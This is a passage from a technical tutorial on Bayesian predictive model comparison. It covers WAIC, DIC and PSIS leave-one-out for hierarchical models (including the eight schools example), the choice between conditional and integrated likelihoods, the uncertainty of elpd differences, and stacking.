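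5. Refit the model without each observation in turn, and combine these draws with the original ones in the bridge estimator.

The last step is usually by far the most expensive, but in ordinary applications the first is often enough.

The limit of 1 nat is a convention, and how much error matters depends on the comparison. An error of 2 nats could change the order of two models that differ by 2 nats, but not of two that differ by 20. There is also little point in spending days on an accurate score for a model that plainly does not fit. With the cockroach counts, it makes more sense to switch to the negative binomial model, whose score is also much easier to compute.

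## Hierarchical models: predicting known groups or new ones

As in the chain of shops example, predicting groups already in the sample and predicting new groups are different tasks, and a different model may be best for each. Most software scores models on one of these tasks by default.

### The eight schools

The standard small example is a study of a test preparation programme, which Rubin analysed in 1981. Eight high schools in New Jersey each ran their own randomised experiment. The data are each school's estimated effect on test scores and its standard error:

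| School | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | 28 | 8 | −3 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| Standard error | 15 | 10 | 16 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 18 |

Gelman and colleagues treat the standard errors $\sigma_j$ as known and write

$$y_j\sim\mathrm{N}(\theta_j,\sigma_j^2),\qquad \theta_j\sim\mathrm{N}(\mu,\tau^2).$$

They compare three models. Complete pooling sets $\tau=0$, so all schools share one effect. No pooling lets $\tau$ go to infinity, so each school's effect depends only on its own result. The hierarchical model estimates $\tau$ from the data, with a flat prior on $\mu$ and $\tau$. The table gives each criterion on the deviance scale, where lower is better, with the effective number of parameters in brackets:

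| | No pooling | Complete pooling | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 70.6 (8) | 61.4 (1) | undefined |
| DIC | 70.6 (8.0) | 61.4 (1.0) | 63.0 (2.8) |
| WAIC | 68.2 (4.0) | 61.2 (0.7) | 61.8 (1.3) |
| Leave-one-out | undefined | 60.8 (0.5) | 62.8 (1.8) |

(Working out the leave-one-out forecasts for complete pooling by hand gives 61.1 instead of 60.8, which does not change the ranking.)

AIC is undefined for the hierarchical model because it needs a maximum likelihood estimate, and maximising over the school effects ignores their common distribution. Leave-one-out cross-validation is undefined for the model without pooling because data from the other seven schools give no information about the eighth.

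The effective number of parameters under DIC is 2.8 for the hierarchical model, although the model has eight school effects. The posterior of $\tau$ concentrates near zero, which pulls the school effects most of the way to their common mean.

Without pooling, WAIC's effective number of parameters is half of DIC's. The posterior of $\theta_j$ is then normal with mean $y_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$. Across posterior draws, the log density of $y_j$ is a constant minus half a squared standard normal variable, so its variance is 1/2. Summing this variance over the eight schools gives 4 effective parameters for WAIC, compared with 8 for DIC. WAIC's fit term, before the penalty, is also 2.8 nats lower than DIC's, because the posterior predictive distribution for each school has twice the variance of DIC's plug-in forecast.

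With complete pooling, WAIC's effective number of parameters would average about 0.9 over data sets. It is only 0.7 here because the eight results lie unusually close together, and observations near the centre of a forecast add little to this number.

The same closeness explains why complete pooling scores best. If all eight true effects were equal, the squares of the schools' distances from the pooled mean of 7.7, each measured in standard errors, should add up to about 7. They add up to 4.7, so the schools differ less than we would expect from chance alone. The hierarchical model still allows for real differences, which makes its forecasts slightly too wide for these data. It scores worse than complete pooling by 0.3 nats on WAIC, 0.8 on DIC and 1.0 on leave-one-out.

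Gelman and colleagues prefer the hierarchical model anyway, because they do not believe that $\tau$ is exactly zero. Complete pooling would imply that school C's programme is as likely to be better than school A's as it is to be worse, even though A's estimate is 31 points higher. They suggest a more informative prior on $\tau$, because the flat prior allows for implausibly large differences between schools, which makes the forecasts more uncertain.

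### When the schools stop informing one another

When these data were rescaled in the previous section, WAIC diverged from exact leave-one-out cross-validation once the scaling factor exceeded about 1.5, and PSIS diverged at larger factors.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that $\mu$ and $\tau$ are known and every school has a standard error of 1. The table gives average log scores per school:

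| Spread between schools, $\tau$ | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second result from the same school | −1.62 | −1.74 | −1.76 |
| WAIC | −1.66 | −1.76 | −1.77 |
| Exact leave-one-out | −1.77 | −2.57 | −3.73 |
| Tail shape $k$ of the leave-one-out weights | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Each school supplies one result, so leaving out that result removes the whole school, and the forecast must come from the common distribution. As the schools' results spread out, this forecast gets wider and its score falls without limit. WAIC's score levels off because the posterior it uses still includes each school's own result. Vehtari and colleagues note that WAIC's correction approaches half a parameter per school, while the leave-one-out correction can exceed the actual number of parameters. The tail shape of the PSIS weights exceeds the limit of 0.7 once $\tau$ exceeds about 1.5 standard errors.

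In this example WAIC comes close to the score for a second result from the same school. Gelman and colleagues interpreted WAIC as an estimate of that score, which Vehtari later called a mistake. The agreement holds only on average. When $\tau=3$, a school whose result lies three standard deviations of the leave-one-out forecast from $\mu$ gets a WAIC score of −2.69. A second result from that school would score −1.74 on average, and exact leave-one-out gives −6.57.

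Vehtari and colleagues also simulated schools with a standard error of 10 and true spreads from 1 to 30, and compared each estimate with the score on independent test data. For moderate spreads, WAIC and PSIS had a smaller typical error than exact leave-one-out. Both are biased towards lpd, which varies less between data sets, and at these spreads the lower variance outweighs the bias. For large spreads the bias is the larger effect and their errors keep growing, while the error of exact leave-one-out stays bounded. Vehtari and colleagues therefore consider exact leave-one-out the safest general choice and PSIS the best of the approximations.

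### Two likelihoods for the same model

With several observations per group, the forecaster can choose which task to score. Let $y_j$ stand for all the data from group $j$, $\theta_j$ for the group's own parameters and $\psi$ for the parameters that all groups share. The conditional likelihood takes the group parameters as given:

$$p(y\mid\theta,\psi)=\prod_j\prod_i p(y_{ij}\mid\theta_j,\psi).$$

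The integrated likelihood averages over them:

$$p(y\mid\psi)=\prod_j\int\Big[\prod_i p(y_{ij}\mid\theta_j,\psi)\Big]\,p(\theta_j\mid\psi)\,d\theta_j.$$

Both lead to the same posterior for $\psi$, but they give different values of DIC and WAIC. The conditional versions score new observations from the same groups, and the integrated versions score new groups. Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, show that conditional WAIC corresponds to leaving out one observation at a time, and integrated WAIC to leaving out one group at a time. The second procedure is leave-one-group-out cross-validation, which estimates

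$$\sum_j\log p(y_j\mid y_{-j}),$$

where $y_{-j}$ is the data from all groups except $j$. Each term is the log of the joint density of a group's whole record.

Consider a retailer with ten weeks of sales from each of 20 regions. Sales vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 1, without any trend, and the regions' means vary with a standard deviation of 2. One model gives the region means a common distribution. A second model also uses each region's average income, which explains three quarters of the variance between regions and so reduces the remaining standard deviation to 1. If the shared parameters are known, the expected log scores are:

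| Prediction | Without income | With income | Gain from income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new week in a known region | −1.465 | −1.462 | 0.003 |
| First week in a new region | −2.224 | −1.766 | 0.458 |
| First ten weeks in a new region, jointly | −16.05 | −15.39 | 0.66 |

Income adds almost nothing for a region with ten weeks of sales, because those sales already show what is normal there. The gain is 0.6 nats over all 200 observations. For a new region, income is the only region-specific information, and the gain is 13 nats over 20 regions. About 70% of that gain comes from the first week, after which the region's own sales start to show its mean.

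A retailer that will keep selling in the same 20 regions can ignore income, but one that is expanding into new regions should use it. The expanding retailer would wrongly leave income out if it chose its model with a criterion based on the conditional likelihood.

The choice of likelihood also changes the parameter count. If the retailer estimates the overall mean but knows both standard deviations, the count for the model without income is 19.5 under the conditional DIC and 1 under the integrated DIC. Merkle and colleagues note that the conditional version always has at least as good an average fit and usually has a much larger penalty. These two differences offset each other more in some models than in others, so the two versions of DIC will often favour different models.

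The eight schools are an awkward case because each group has only one observation. Gelman and colleagues used the conditional likelihood for WAIC there, but according to Merkle and colleagues, conditional WAIC has no rationale with one observation per group. The integrated likelihood would treat each result as a draw from $\mathrm{N}(\mu,\sigma_j^2+\tau^2)$. It would also make it possible to compute AIC for the hierarchical model. This likelihood is highest at $\tau=0$, where the model fits as well as complete pooling but has two parameters instead of one, so its AIC is 63.4. That figure is only a rough guide, because an estimate at the edge of its range violates the conditions behind AIC.

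### What common software computes

Spiegelhalter and colleagues raised this issue in 2002 under the name of the model's "focus", but Merkle and colleagues found that applied work hardly ever discusses it. In many cases the software makes the choice. Merkle (2026), in *Nuances of Information Criteria for Bayesian Psychometric Models*, lists what common programs do:

| Software | Likelihood |
|---|---|
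| blavaan | Integrated |
| Mplus | Often integrated for DIC, but conditional for some complex models |
| Blimp | Often conditional for DIC, but integrated for some multilevel models |
| brms | Conditional |
| Models written in BUGS, JAGS or Stan | Nearly always conditional |

The conditional likelihood is the usual default because MCMC simulates the group parameters, so the program already has the conditional densities. The integrated likelihood needs extra computation. BUGS and JAGS can also give different DIC values for the same model and likelihood, because BUGS uses the original parameter count and JAGS uses one based on Plummer's proposal.

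Merkle suggests checking the effective number of parameters to find out which likelihood a program used. If it is close to the number of parameters a non-Bayesian analysis would count, the program probably integrated out the group parameters. A value close to the number of observations suggests, but does not prove, that the program used the conditional likelihood. In the retail example, a count near 20 would indicate a conditional criterion and a count near 1 an integrated one.

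Conditional criteria tend to favour more complex models. Merkle attributes this to the kind of prediction they evaluate. Extra parameters that adapt a model to particular people or regions can be useful when the new data come from those same groups. They don't help predict data from other groups, so a criterion for that task has to penalise overfitting to the groups in the sample.

Conditional criteria also have more simulation error, because they depend on at least one simulated parameter for every group. Merkle recommends starting with twice as many posterior draws as accurate posterior means require, and monitoring the effective sample size of the log-likelihood. WAIC's agreement with leave-one-out is a large-sample result, but a conditional likelihood gains parameters with every new group. Conditional WAIC may therefore never converge to leave-one-out, a point Merkle credits to Millar's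 *Conditional vs marginal estimation of the predictive loss of hierarchical models* (2018).

For these reasons Merkle recommends the integrated likelihood as the default. This makes sense in psychometrics, where the people who took a test are usually a sample from a larger population. Forecasters often want predictions for a fixed set of regions, shops or products that they already have data on. The conditional likelihood may match that task, in which case its noise is a reason to run a longer simulation rather than switch to the integrated likelihood, which scores predictions for new groups.

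Models with more than two levels offer more prediction tasks to choose from. Merkle describes students in schools, where each student answers several questions and both students and schools have their own parameters. Integrating out neither set of parameters measures how well the model predicts new answers from the same students. Integrating out only the student parameters measures prediction for new students in the same schools, which could suit a study that holds particular schools accountable. Integrating out both measures prediction for new students in new schools.

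### Two ways an integrated criterion can surprise

Merkle gives two examples of why integrated criteria also need care. The first concerns the accuracy of the integral. He fitted a model with one hidden trait per person to 1,018 people's answers to six questions about science from a "nerdiness" questionnaire. The answers were on a five-point scale, so the integral over the hidden trait has no simple formula. He compared two approximations, quadrature and GHK. Quadrature takes a weighted sum of the integrand's values at a few chosen points, called nodes. GHK averages over simulated values of the continuous responses that, in the model, underlie the five-point answers.

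Eight quadrature nodes were enough for an accurate result, and fewer usually came close. With few simulated values per person, GHK made both DIC and leave-one-out slightly too high. The error was well within one standard error of the leave-one-out estimate. But when Merkle compared the accurate and crude results as if they came from two different models, the difference was at least 10 times its own standard error. Both results use the same people, so most of the uncertainty cancels in the difference, while the numerical error remains. Cruder approximations reduced computing time by at most 30%, too little to justify the error. Merkle advises particular caution when the competing models have different numbers of hidden traits, because the approximation may then be worse for one model than for the other.

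The second example shows how a wrong model affects the parameter count. Merkle simulated 200 groups of 50 people, with four measurements per person. In half of the groups, he multiplied the within-group variances and covariances by a factor between 1 and 4. He then fitted a 20-parameter model that assumed the same variances and covariances in every group.

DIC's count stayed near 20 whatever the factor. The count from integrated PSIS rose with the factor, and the standard error of the whole criterion rose from 282 to 1,717. Every k-hat remained in the good range. Merkle compares this to the rescaled eight schools, since in both cases data from existing groups provide little information about a new one. However, the computation failed for the rescaled schools, whereas here the good k-hat values indicate that it works, and the problem is that the model is wrong. Merkle prefers the rising count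 to DIC's stable one because it is a sign that the analyst should check the model. The rising count also limits his rule for identifying the likelihood, since an integrated criterion can produce a count far above the number of shared parameters when the model fits badly.

### The case for a joint likelihood

Some researchers use a third likelihood, which multiplies the conditional density of a group's data by the density of its parameters:

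$$p(y_j,\theta_j\mid\psi)=p(y_j\mid\theta_j,\psi)\,p(\theta_j\mid\psi).$$

This is the integrand of the integrated likelihood, so it requires no integration. In 2019, Zhang, Tao and colleagues recommended a DIC based on it for test data from students in schools. In their simulations, this DIC selected the true model more often than the integrated DIC did.

Merkle mainly objects that the joint likelihood has no clear relation to cross-validation. An analyst can leave out a student's answers and predict them, but it is unclear what leaving out the student's ability would mean, because nobody observes it. He adds that including the simulated parameters makes the criterion very noisy, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. He also doubts that finding the true model is a relevant test when no candidate is true.

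The two sides are partly judging different things. The simulations are evidence that the joint DIC can identify the model that generated the data, at least in the settings studied, but they do not show that it estimates forecast accuracy. Merkle's objection carries more weight for a forecaster, though he does agree with Zhang and colleagues that integrated criteria can be hard to compute.

### Why leaving out a whole group is difficult

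Leaving out a group changes the posterior of its parameters far more than leaving out one observation does. In the retail model without income, the posterior standard deviation of a region's mean is 0.31 given ten weeks of sales. Removing one week changes this little, but removing all ten leaves only the common distribution of the regional means, which has a standard deviation of 2.

This determines how well reweighting works. With known shared parameters and $n$ weeks per region, the tail shapes of the weights are

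$$k_{\text{one week}}=\frac{1}{n+1/\tau^2},\qquad k_{\text{whole region}}=\frac{n}{n+1/\tau^2}.$$

With ten weeks and $\tau=2$ these are 0.10 and 0.98. PSIS can easily approximate leaving out a single week, but leaving out a region is beyond its reliable range, and more weeks per region make the approximation worse.

The first formula also shows why PSIS can fail for single observations in very small groups. With one week per region, $k$ is 0.8, but it stays below 0.5 with two or more weeks. Bindoff (2026), in *Partial pooling predicts cross-validation reliability*, uses this relationship to predict failures of PSIS before computing any weights. His measure, structural leverage, is the share of the information about a group's parameter that comes from one observation. In the retail model it equals $k_{\text{one week}}$. In simulations with normal data, a randomly chosen observation with a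 k-hat above 0.7 had higher structural leverage than a randomly chosen one from the rest 96% of the time. For logistic models the figure was 81%.

K-fold cross-validation avoids reweighting. The retailer could divide the 20 regions into ten pairs and refit the model ten times, leaving out one pair each time. Vehtari and colleagues recommend dividing the data by group when diagnostics suggest that PSIS or WAIC is unreliable and the aim is to predict new groups.

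### Integrating out the group parameters

The alternative is to remove the group parameters from the computation. The analyst can do this after fitting the model, using the saved draws:

1. Take the shared parameters $\psi^s$ from each posterior draw and ignore the simulated group parameters.
2. For each group, compute the integral $p(y_j\mid\psi^s)$.
3. Put the logarithms in a table with one row per draw and one column per group.
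4. Apply PSIS or WAIC to this table as if each group were one observation.

The weights now depend only on the shared parameters, and one group among many usually provides little information about them. If the retailer knows both standard deviations but estimates the overall mean from the 20 regions, the tail shape for leaving out a region falls from 0.98 to 0.05.

Integration can also help when leaving out single observations. For observation $i$ in group $j$, one computes

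$$p(y_{ij}\mid y_{j,-i},\psi^s)=\frac{p(y_j\mid\psi^s)}{p(y_{j,-i}\mid\psi^s)},$$

where $y_{j,-i}$ is the rest of the group's data. The inverse of this density replaces the usual weight. In this case integration changes only the computation. As Bindoff points out, the target is still the density of the observation given all the others, including those in its own group. Whether cross-validation predicts known or new groups depends on what it leaves out. DIC and WAIC leave nothing out, so for them the likelihood determines the task.

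The new weight $\bar W(\psi)$ is the average of the old weight $W$ over the group parameters, given the shared ones and the data. A standard identity splits the variance of the old weights into two parts:

$$\mathrm{var}(W)=\mathrm{var}\big(\bar W(\psi)\big)+\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{var}(W\mid\psi)\big].$$

Integration removes the second part, so it cannot increase the variance. It makes an infinite variance finite only if the infinite part came from the group parameters. When the data barely determine the shared parameters, as can happen with very few groups, the new weights can still fail.

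How to compute the integral depends on the model:

- With normal data and normally distributed group effects, there is an exact formula. A region's ten weeks of sales have a joint normal distribution in which each week has variance $1+\tau^2$ and each pair of weeks has covariance $\tau^2$.
- With one or two parameters per group, quadrature works for most kinds of data. Merkle and colleagues place the nodes using the posterior mean and standard deviation of each group's parameters, which are available from the fitted model.
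- With more parameters per group, quadrature becomes too slow. Fifteen nodes per parameter make 225 evaluations for two parameters and about 760,000 for five. A Laplace approximation is faster. It replaces the integrand with a normal curve around its peak, and importance sampling can then correct the error.

Even an exact formula can be slow to compute when groups are large. In Merkle's example, a school has 30 students with five measurements each, which gives a 150-dimensional normal distribution. Matrix identities reduce the calculation to five-by-five matrices.

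### What integration achieved in tests

Bindoff tested integration on counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. In a hierarchical model for these data, 97 observations had a k-hat above the limit. Moment matching failed to correct 37 of them and did not make the total more accurate. Integration matched the result of an exact refit, which had taken 82 minutes.

The errors changed the conclusion when Bindoff compared this model with a negative binomial model and divided the difference in elpd by its standard error. PSIS gave a ratio of 4.9 in favour of the more complex model, which would normally look decisive. Refitting the model only for observations above the recommended k-hat limit reduced the ratio to 3.4. The exact analysis and integration both gave 1.0, so the data did not distinguish the two models.

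In their tests, Vehtari and Bockting left out whole groups from the data for nine hierarchical models, with between 18 and 316 groups per data set. When the simulation included the group parameters, PSIS overestimated elpd by 7 to 340 nats. After they integrated those parameters out, its average error was at most 0.38 nats for eight of the nine models.

The exception was a model of pupil size with 20 subjects, where integrated PSIS was still 27 nats too high. Removing one subject with 120 observations moved the posterior of the shared parameters a long way, and integrating out that subject's own parameters cannot fix this. Integration did work in a second model for the same data, which let the scale of the measurement noise differ between subjects. This suggests that the assumption of equal noise gave the one subject so much influence. If so, a better model would be the more useful fix.

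Refitting without each group can also give inaccurate estimates. The remaining data contain no information about the missing group's parameters, so the usual procedure draws them from the common distribution. If the group has many observations, very few draws are close to values that fit its data, and the average density depends on those few. For both pupil models, the estimate from refitting was about 48 nats too low. Integration removed the error for the model with varying noise, but only reduced it to 30 nats for the other.

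The mixture method also failed for all nine models before integration, because a few hard-to-predict groups took up most of the mixture. With integration, it came within 0.8 nats of the reference for every model except the one with the influential subject.

### Errors that the diagnostics cannot detect

A poor approximation of the integral affects every draw and every run in the same way, so it cannot be detected from k-hat or the estimated simulation error. Vehtari and Bockting found this in a model with 316 groups and five parameters per group. With a plain Laplace approximation, integrated PSIS was 22 nats too low, about 0.07 nats per group, but the highest k-hat was 0.44 and every run passed their trust rule. The integrated mixture method had the same error, so comparing the two methods would not have exposed it. Correcting the approximation with importance sampling removed the error.

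Quadrature can fail in the same way. Bindoff uses 64 nodes and spreads them according to the common distribution of the group parameters. When a group has many observations, its integrand has a narrow peak that few nodes fall on. For the pupil model with varying noise, a rule of this kind gave results 4.5 to 7 nats too low, and the diagnostics again looked normal. A rule centred on the peak of each group's integrand was accurate to within a few tenths of a nat. Vehtari and Bockting suggest checking a quadrature rule by increasing the number of nodes until the result stops changing.

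## When a difference between two models can be trusted

A leave-one-out score depends on the data observed, even when it is computed exactly. Sales data from a different year, for example, would give different scores and could reverse the ranking of two models. A forecaster needs to know how much of the difference could be due to chance before acting on the ranking.

### Comparing the models point by point

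Leave-one-out gives each model one log score per observation. To compare models A and B, we take the difference for each observation and add these differences up:

$$d_i=\log p_A(y_i\mid y_{-i})-\log p_B(y_i\mid y_{-i}),\qquad \hat\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i.$$

The usual standard error of the total is $\sqrt n\,s_d$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ differences. Here are invented scores for eight weeks at the bakery:

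| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1.0 | −1.2 | −3.0 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −2.4 | −1.1 | −1.3 | −12.4 |
| Model B | −1.6 | −1.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −14.6 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

A leads by 2.2 nats, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.41, which gives the lead a standard error of 1.15. If the two totals were treated as independent, their standard errors of 2.1 and 2.7 would combine to 3.5, and the lead would look like noise.

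Pairing matters because some weeks are hard for every model to forecast. Both models score badly in weeks 3 and 6, and this shared variation cancels in the differences. Plotting the differences is also useful. Week 3 alone accounts for 0.9 of the 2.2 nats, so a forecaster might want to find out what happened that week.

### Three kinds of error

The standard error above describes sampling error, which arises because the data are finite. Only more observations reduce it. Monte Carlo error comes from using a finite number of posterior draws, and a longer simulation reduces it. If each model's total has a Monte Carlo error of 1 nat, the limit that Vehtari and Bockting use, the difference between the totals has a Monte Carlo error of about 1.4 nats. That hardly matters when the sampling error is 10 nats, but it does when the sampling error is 1.15 nats.

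Bias shifts the estimated difference in one direction, and the standard error does not measure it. A common source is a poor PSIS approximation. In the July 2026 manual of the loo package, Vehtari and colleagues warn that the comparison may favour the model with more high k-hat values. The effect can be large, as in Bindoff's count data, where the lead shrank from 4.9 standard errors to 1.0 after an exact computation.

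### What the standard error leaves out

The standard error measures how much the estimated difference would vary between data sets. But a forecaster wants to know how far the estimate lies from the true difference in elpd, and that difference also varies, because each data set produces different fitted models. The variance of the error is

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat\Delta-\Delta)=\mathrm{var}(\hat\Delta)+\mathrm{var}(\Delta)-2\,\mathrm{cov}(\hat\Delta,\Delta).$$

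The usual formula estimates only the first term on the right. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020; published in *Bayesian Analysis* in 2025) points out that the covariance is generally small or negative, so the full variance is usually larger than this term. The first term is itself difficult to estimate because each observation helps to fit the models that predict the others, so the $d_i$ are not independent. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no generally unbiased estimator of this variance exists.

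The problem is worst when two models make nearly the same predictions. Suppose the bakery's long-run mean really is 12. One model fixes it at 12 and the other estimates it with a flat prior. After a long record, let $z$ be the distance of $\bar y$ from 12, measured in standard errors of $\bar y$. Working through the log scores gives a true lead of $z^2/2$ for the fixed model, while leave-one-out estimates it as $1-z^2/2$ with a standard error of about $|z|$:

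| $z$ | Estimated lead of the fixed model | Reported standard error | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | near 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

The estimate is right on average, but it moves in the opposite direction to the true difference, as in Watanabe's experiment. In about 35% of data sets the fixed model appears to lead by more than two standard errors, and in all of these its true lead is at most 0.1 nats. More data would not help, because $z$ has the same distribution however long the record is.

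Sivula and colleagues prove this kind of result for linear regression. When one model has an additional predictor with no effect, the skewness of the error tends to −2.83 as the data grow. The error in the bakery example, $1-z^2$, has the same skewness. If the predictor has any effect, the skewness tends to zero and the larger model's lead eventually exceeds its standard error, though this may take a very large data set if the effect is very small.

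They also simulated 2,000 data sets for each of many settings, with between 16 and 1,024 observations, and compared regressions with and without one predictor. The standard error was mostly too small when the predictor had little effect or there were few observations. In further simulations with 128 observations and a coefficient of 0.5, the normal approximation worked well, including for Poisson, spline and hierarchical models. In the plain linear case, a coefficient of that size gives the larger model a lead of roughly 14 nats. Replacing the normal approximation with a Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the $d_i$ at random, made no practical difference, because the individual differences carry little information about the skewness of the error.

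Misspecified models can also bias the estimated difference. When Sivula and colleagues moved the mean of one observation by 20 standard deviations, the resulting bias could exaggerate the lead, shrink it or reverse its sign, depending on the setting. As the outlier grew, the error became less skewed but more biased, so a symmetric interval of the right width would still be in the wrong place. They therefore advise checking each model against the data, and improving it if necessary, before comparing scores.

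They consider a data set small if it has fewer than about 100 observations. The standard error is then unreliable even for well-specified models whose predictions differ. For leave-one-group-out cross-validation with one joint score per group, they expect the number of groups to matter instead of the number of observations, so a thousand sales records from 20 regions would count as a small data set.

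### What the loo package reports

The package's comparison function puts the model with the highest estimated elpd first and gives every other model's difference from it, with a paired standard error. Since these checks entered the package, the output also includes three columns that help to interpret the difference:

- *p_worse* is the probability that a model predicts worse than the top one, according to the normal approximation. It is always at least 0.5, because the models are already in order.
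- *diag_diff* warns of fewer than 100 observations or a difference of less than 4 nats. If both apply, only the warning about sample size appears.
- *diag_elpd* counts the observations whose k-hat is too high.

The manual suggests doubling the standard error as a rough precaution when there are fewer than 100 observations. For the eight weeks above, *p_worse* for model B is 0.97, and doubling the standard error lowers it to 0.83. The usual recommendation is to treat the models as similar in predictive performance when the difference is below 4 nats.

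Applied researchers have turned this advice into a decision rule. *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology* (2026) counts one model as substantially better if it leads by more than 4 nats and by more than twice the standard error. Otherwise it reports no meaningful difference in accuracy. That conclusion is too strong, because a lead can fail the test when there are too few data to tell the models apart. For example, a lead of 30 nats with a standard error of 20 fails, but the models may still differ greatly.

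### When a few outliers decide the ranking

A low density at one observation can outweigh good forecasts of many others, since the log score has no lower limit. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, illustrate this with data of which 80% come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 20% have the same mean but a standard deviation of 10. One candidate is the standard normal distribution, which describes the bulk of the data exactly. The other is a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, wrongly centred at 3. Their expected log scores are approximately:

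| | Bulk of the data | Outlying component | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, centred at 0 | −1.4 | −50.9 | −11.3 |
| Student-t, centred at 3 | −3.5 | −5.6 | −3.9 |

The Student-t distribution wins easily, although it is about 2 nats worse for four fifths of the data. Choi and colleagues propose replacing the log score with

$$S_\beta(p,y)=\frac{p(y)^{\beta-1}}{\beta-1}-\frac1\beta\int p(t)^\beta\,dt.$$

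As $\beta$ approaches 1, this becomes the log score, apart from a constant. For larger $\beta$, the score remains proper, and an observation with a density near zero can worsen it by only a limited amount. With $\beta=2$, the ranking in the example reverses, and the expected scores are about 0.09 for the normal distribution and −0.06 for the Student-t.

The method also replaces the log-likelihood with this score when updating the prior, so the same score is used to fit and judge each model. It computes the leave-one-out version with an adapted form of PSIS. On microbial and forensic data, the new criterion could select a different model from the log score.

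Whether the different choice is better depends on how much harm surprises do. A baker who risks only a few unsold loaves may care mostly about ordinary weeks, but an insurer cannot accept a forecast that treats one event in five as practically impossible. Neither candidate is satisfactory in this example, and a heavy-tailed distribution centred at 0 is the obvious next model to try.

As another alternative, the loo package offers leave-one-out versions of the continuous ranked probability score and a scaled form of it. Sivula and colleagues note that this score may be less sensitive to outliers, but nobody has worked out how using it affects the uncertainty of a comparison.

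### Choosing among many models

Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours models that were lucky. Suppose 100 models predict equally well and their estimated elpds have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 nats. The highest estimate will exceed the average by about 7.5 nats. With 12 models, the lead would still be about 4.9 nats. In practice the effect is usually smaller, because the models share data and so their errors are correlated.

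When someone compares more than 11 models, the loo package recalculates the differences from the median model and uses a method that McLatchie and Vehtari published in 2024 to check whether the best results could be due to chance. If the check raises a warning, the manual recommends against selecting a model by leave-one-out.

One alternative it suggests is projection predictive selection. The forecaster first builds a large model with all the plausible predictors, using priors that keep it from overfitting, and checks it carefully. The forecaster then searches for smaller models that closely reproduce the large model's forecasts. Because the target is a smooth set of forecasts rather than the noisy observations, luck has less influence on the choice.

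The other alternative is to average the models' forecasts. Stacking chooses weights $w_k$, none negative and adding up to 1, that maximise the leave-one-out score of the combined forecast:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k).$$

Suppose one model gives densities of 0.4 in ordinary weeks and 0.1 in holiday weeks, another does the reverse, and the two kinds of week are equally common. Either model alone has an average log score of −1.61 nats per week. An equal mixture always gives a density of 0.25, which scores −1.39. Stacking finds such combinations because it uses information about how the forecasts complement each other, not just each model's total score.

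A simpler scheme, called pseudo-BMA, makes each model's weight proportional to the exponential of its estimated elpd. With two models, a lead of 2 nats gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding an exact copy of the weaker model reduces the leader's weight to 0.79. A copy cannot improve a stacked forecast, so adding one need not change the leader's stacking weight. The package uses stacking by default and offers a version of pseudo-BMA that allows for sampling error as an alternative that takes less computation.

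### A law that never fails

Leave-one-out has an awkward property for researchers who compare models to find out which theory is true. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, consider $n$ trials that all succeed. Under one model, a general law, every trial succeeds. The other model gives the probability of success a uniform prior between 0 and 1.

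The law predicts every result with certainty and scores 0. After $n-1$ successes, the rival gives the remaining one a probability of $n/(n+1)$. The law's total lead under leave-one-out is therefore

$$n\log\frac{n+1}{n},$$

which tends to 1 nat. The evidence for the rival, its probability of the whole record, is $\int_0^1\theta^n\,d\theta=1/(n+1)$, so the log evidence ratio in favour of the law is $\log(n+1)$:

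| Successes in a row | Leave-one-out lead | Log evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 4.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 9.21 |

As successes accumulate, the rival assigns them a higher probability. Its loss on each left-out trial shrinks to about $1/n$, so the total over $n$ trials stays near 1. The evidence grows because it also includes the rival's forecasts from early in the record, which were based on few successes.

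The limit depends on the prior. A beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$ gives $b$ nats, and with $a=b=0.5$ the law's lead falls from 0.69 towards 0.5 as more successes arrive. Gronau and Wagenmakers find this fall hard to accept in a measure of support. For all the priors of the types they consider, they also get a limit of 1 nat when a fair coin lands heads exactly half the time, and when a normal mean of zero is tested with a sample mean of exactly zero ($z=0$ in the bakery example). Under pseudo-BMA, a lead of 1 nat gives the simpler model a weight of only 0.73, even with unlimited data.

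An early blog reply, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, calls this a known limitation of leave-one-out when people use it in a way its proponents do not recommend. In the published reply, *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) add that the rival model contains the law as a special case. After many successes, the rival's posterior for the success probability concentrates near 1, and the two models make almost the same forecasts. Vehtari and colleagues see little difference between reporting that the law fits best and reporting that the rival fits best with a success probability near 1. They also object to assuming that one of the candidate models is true, which they think is almost never so in practice.

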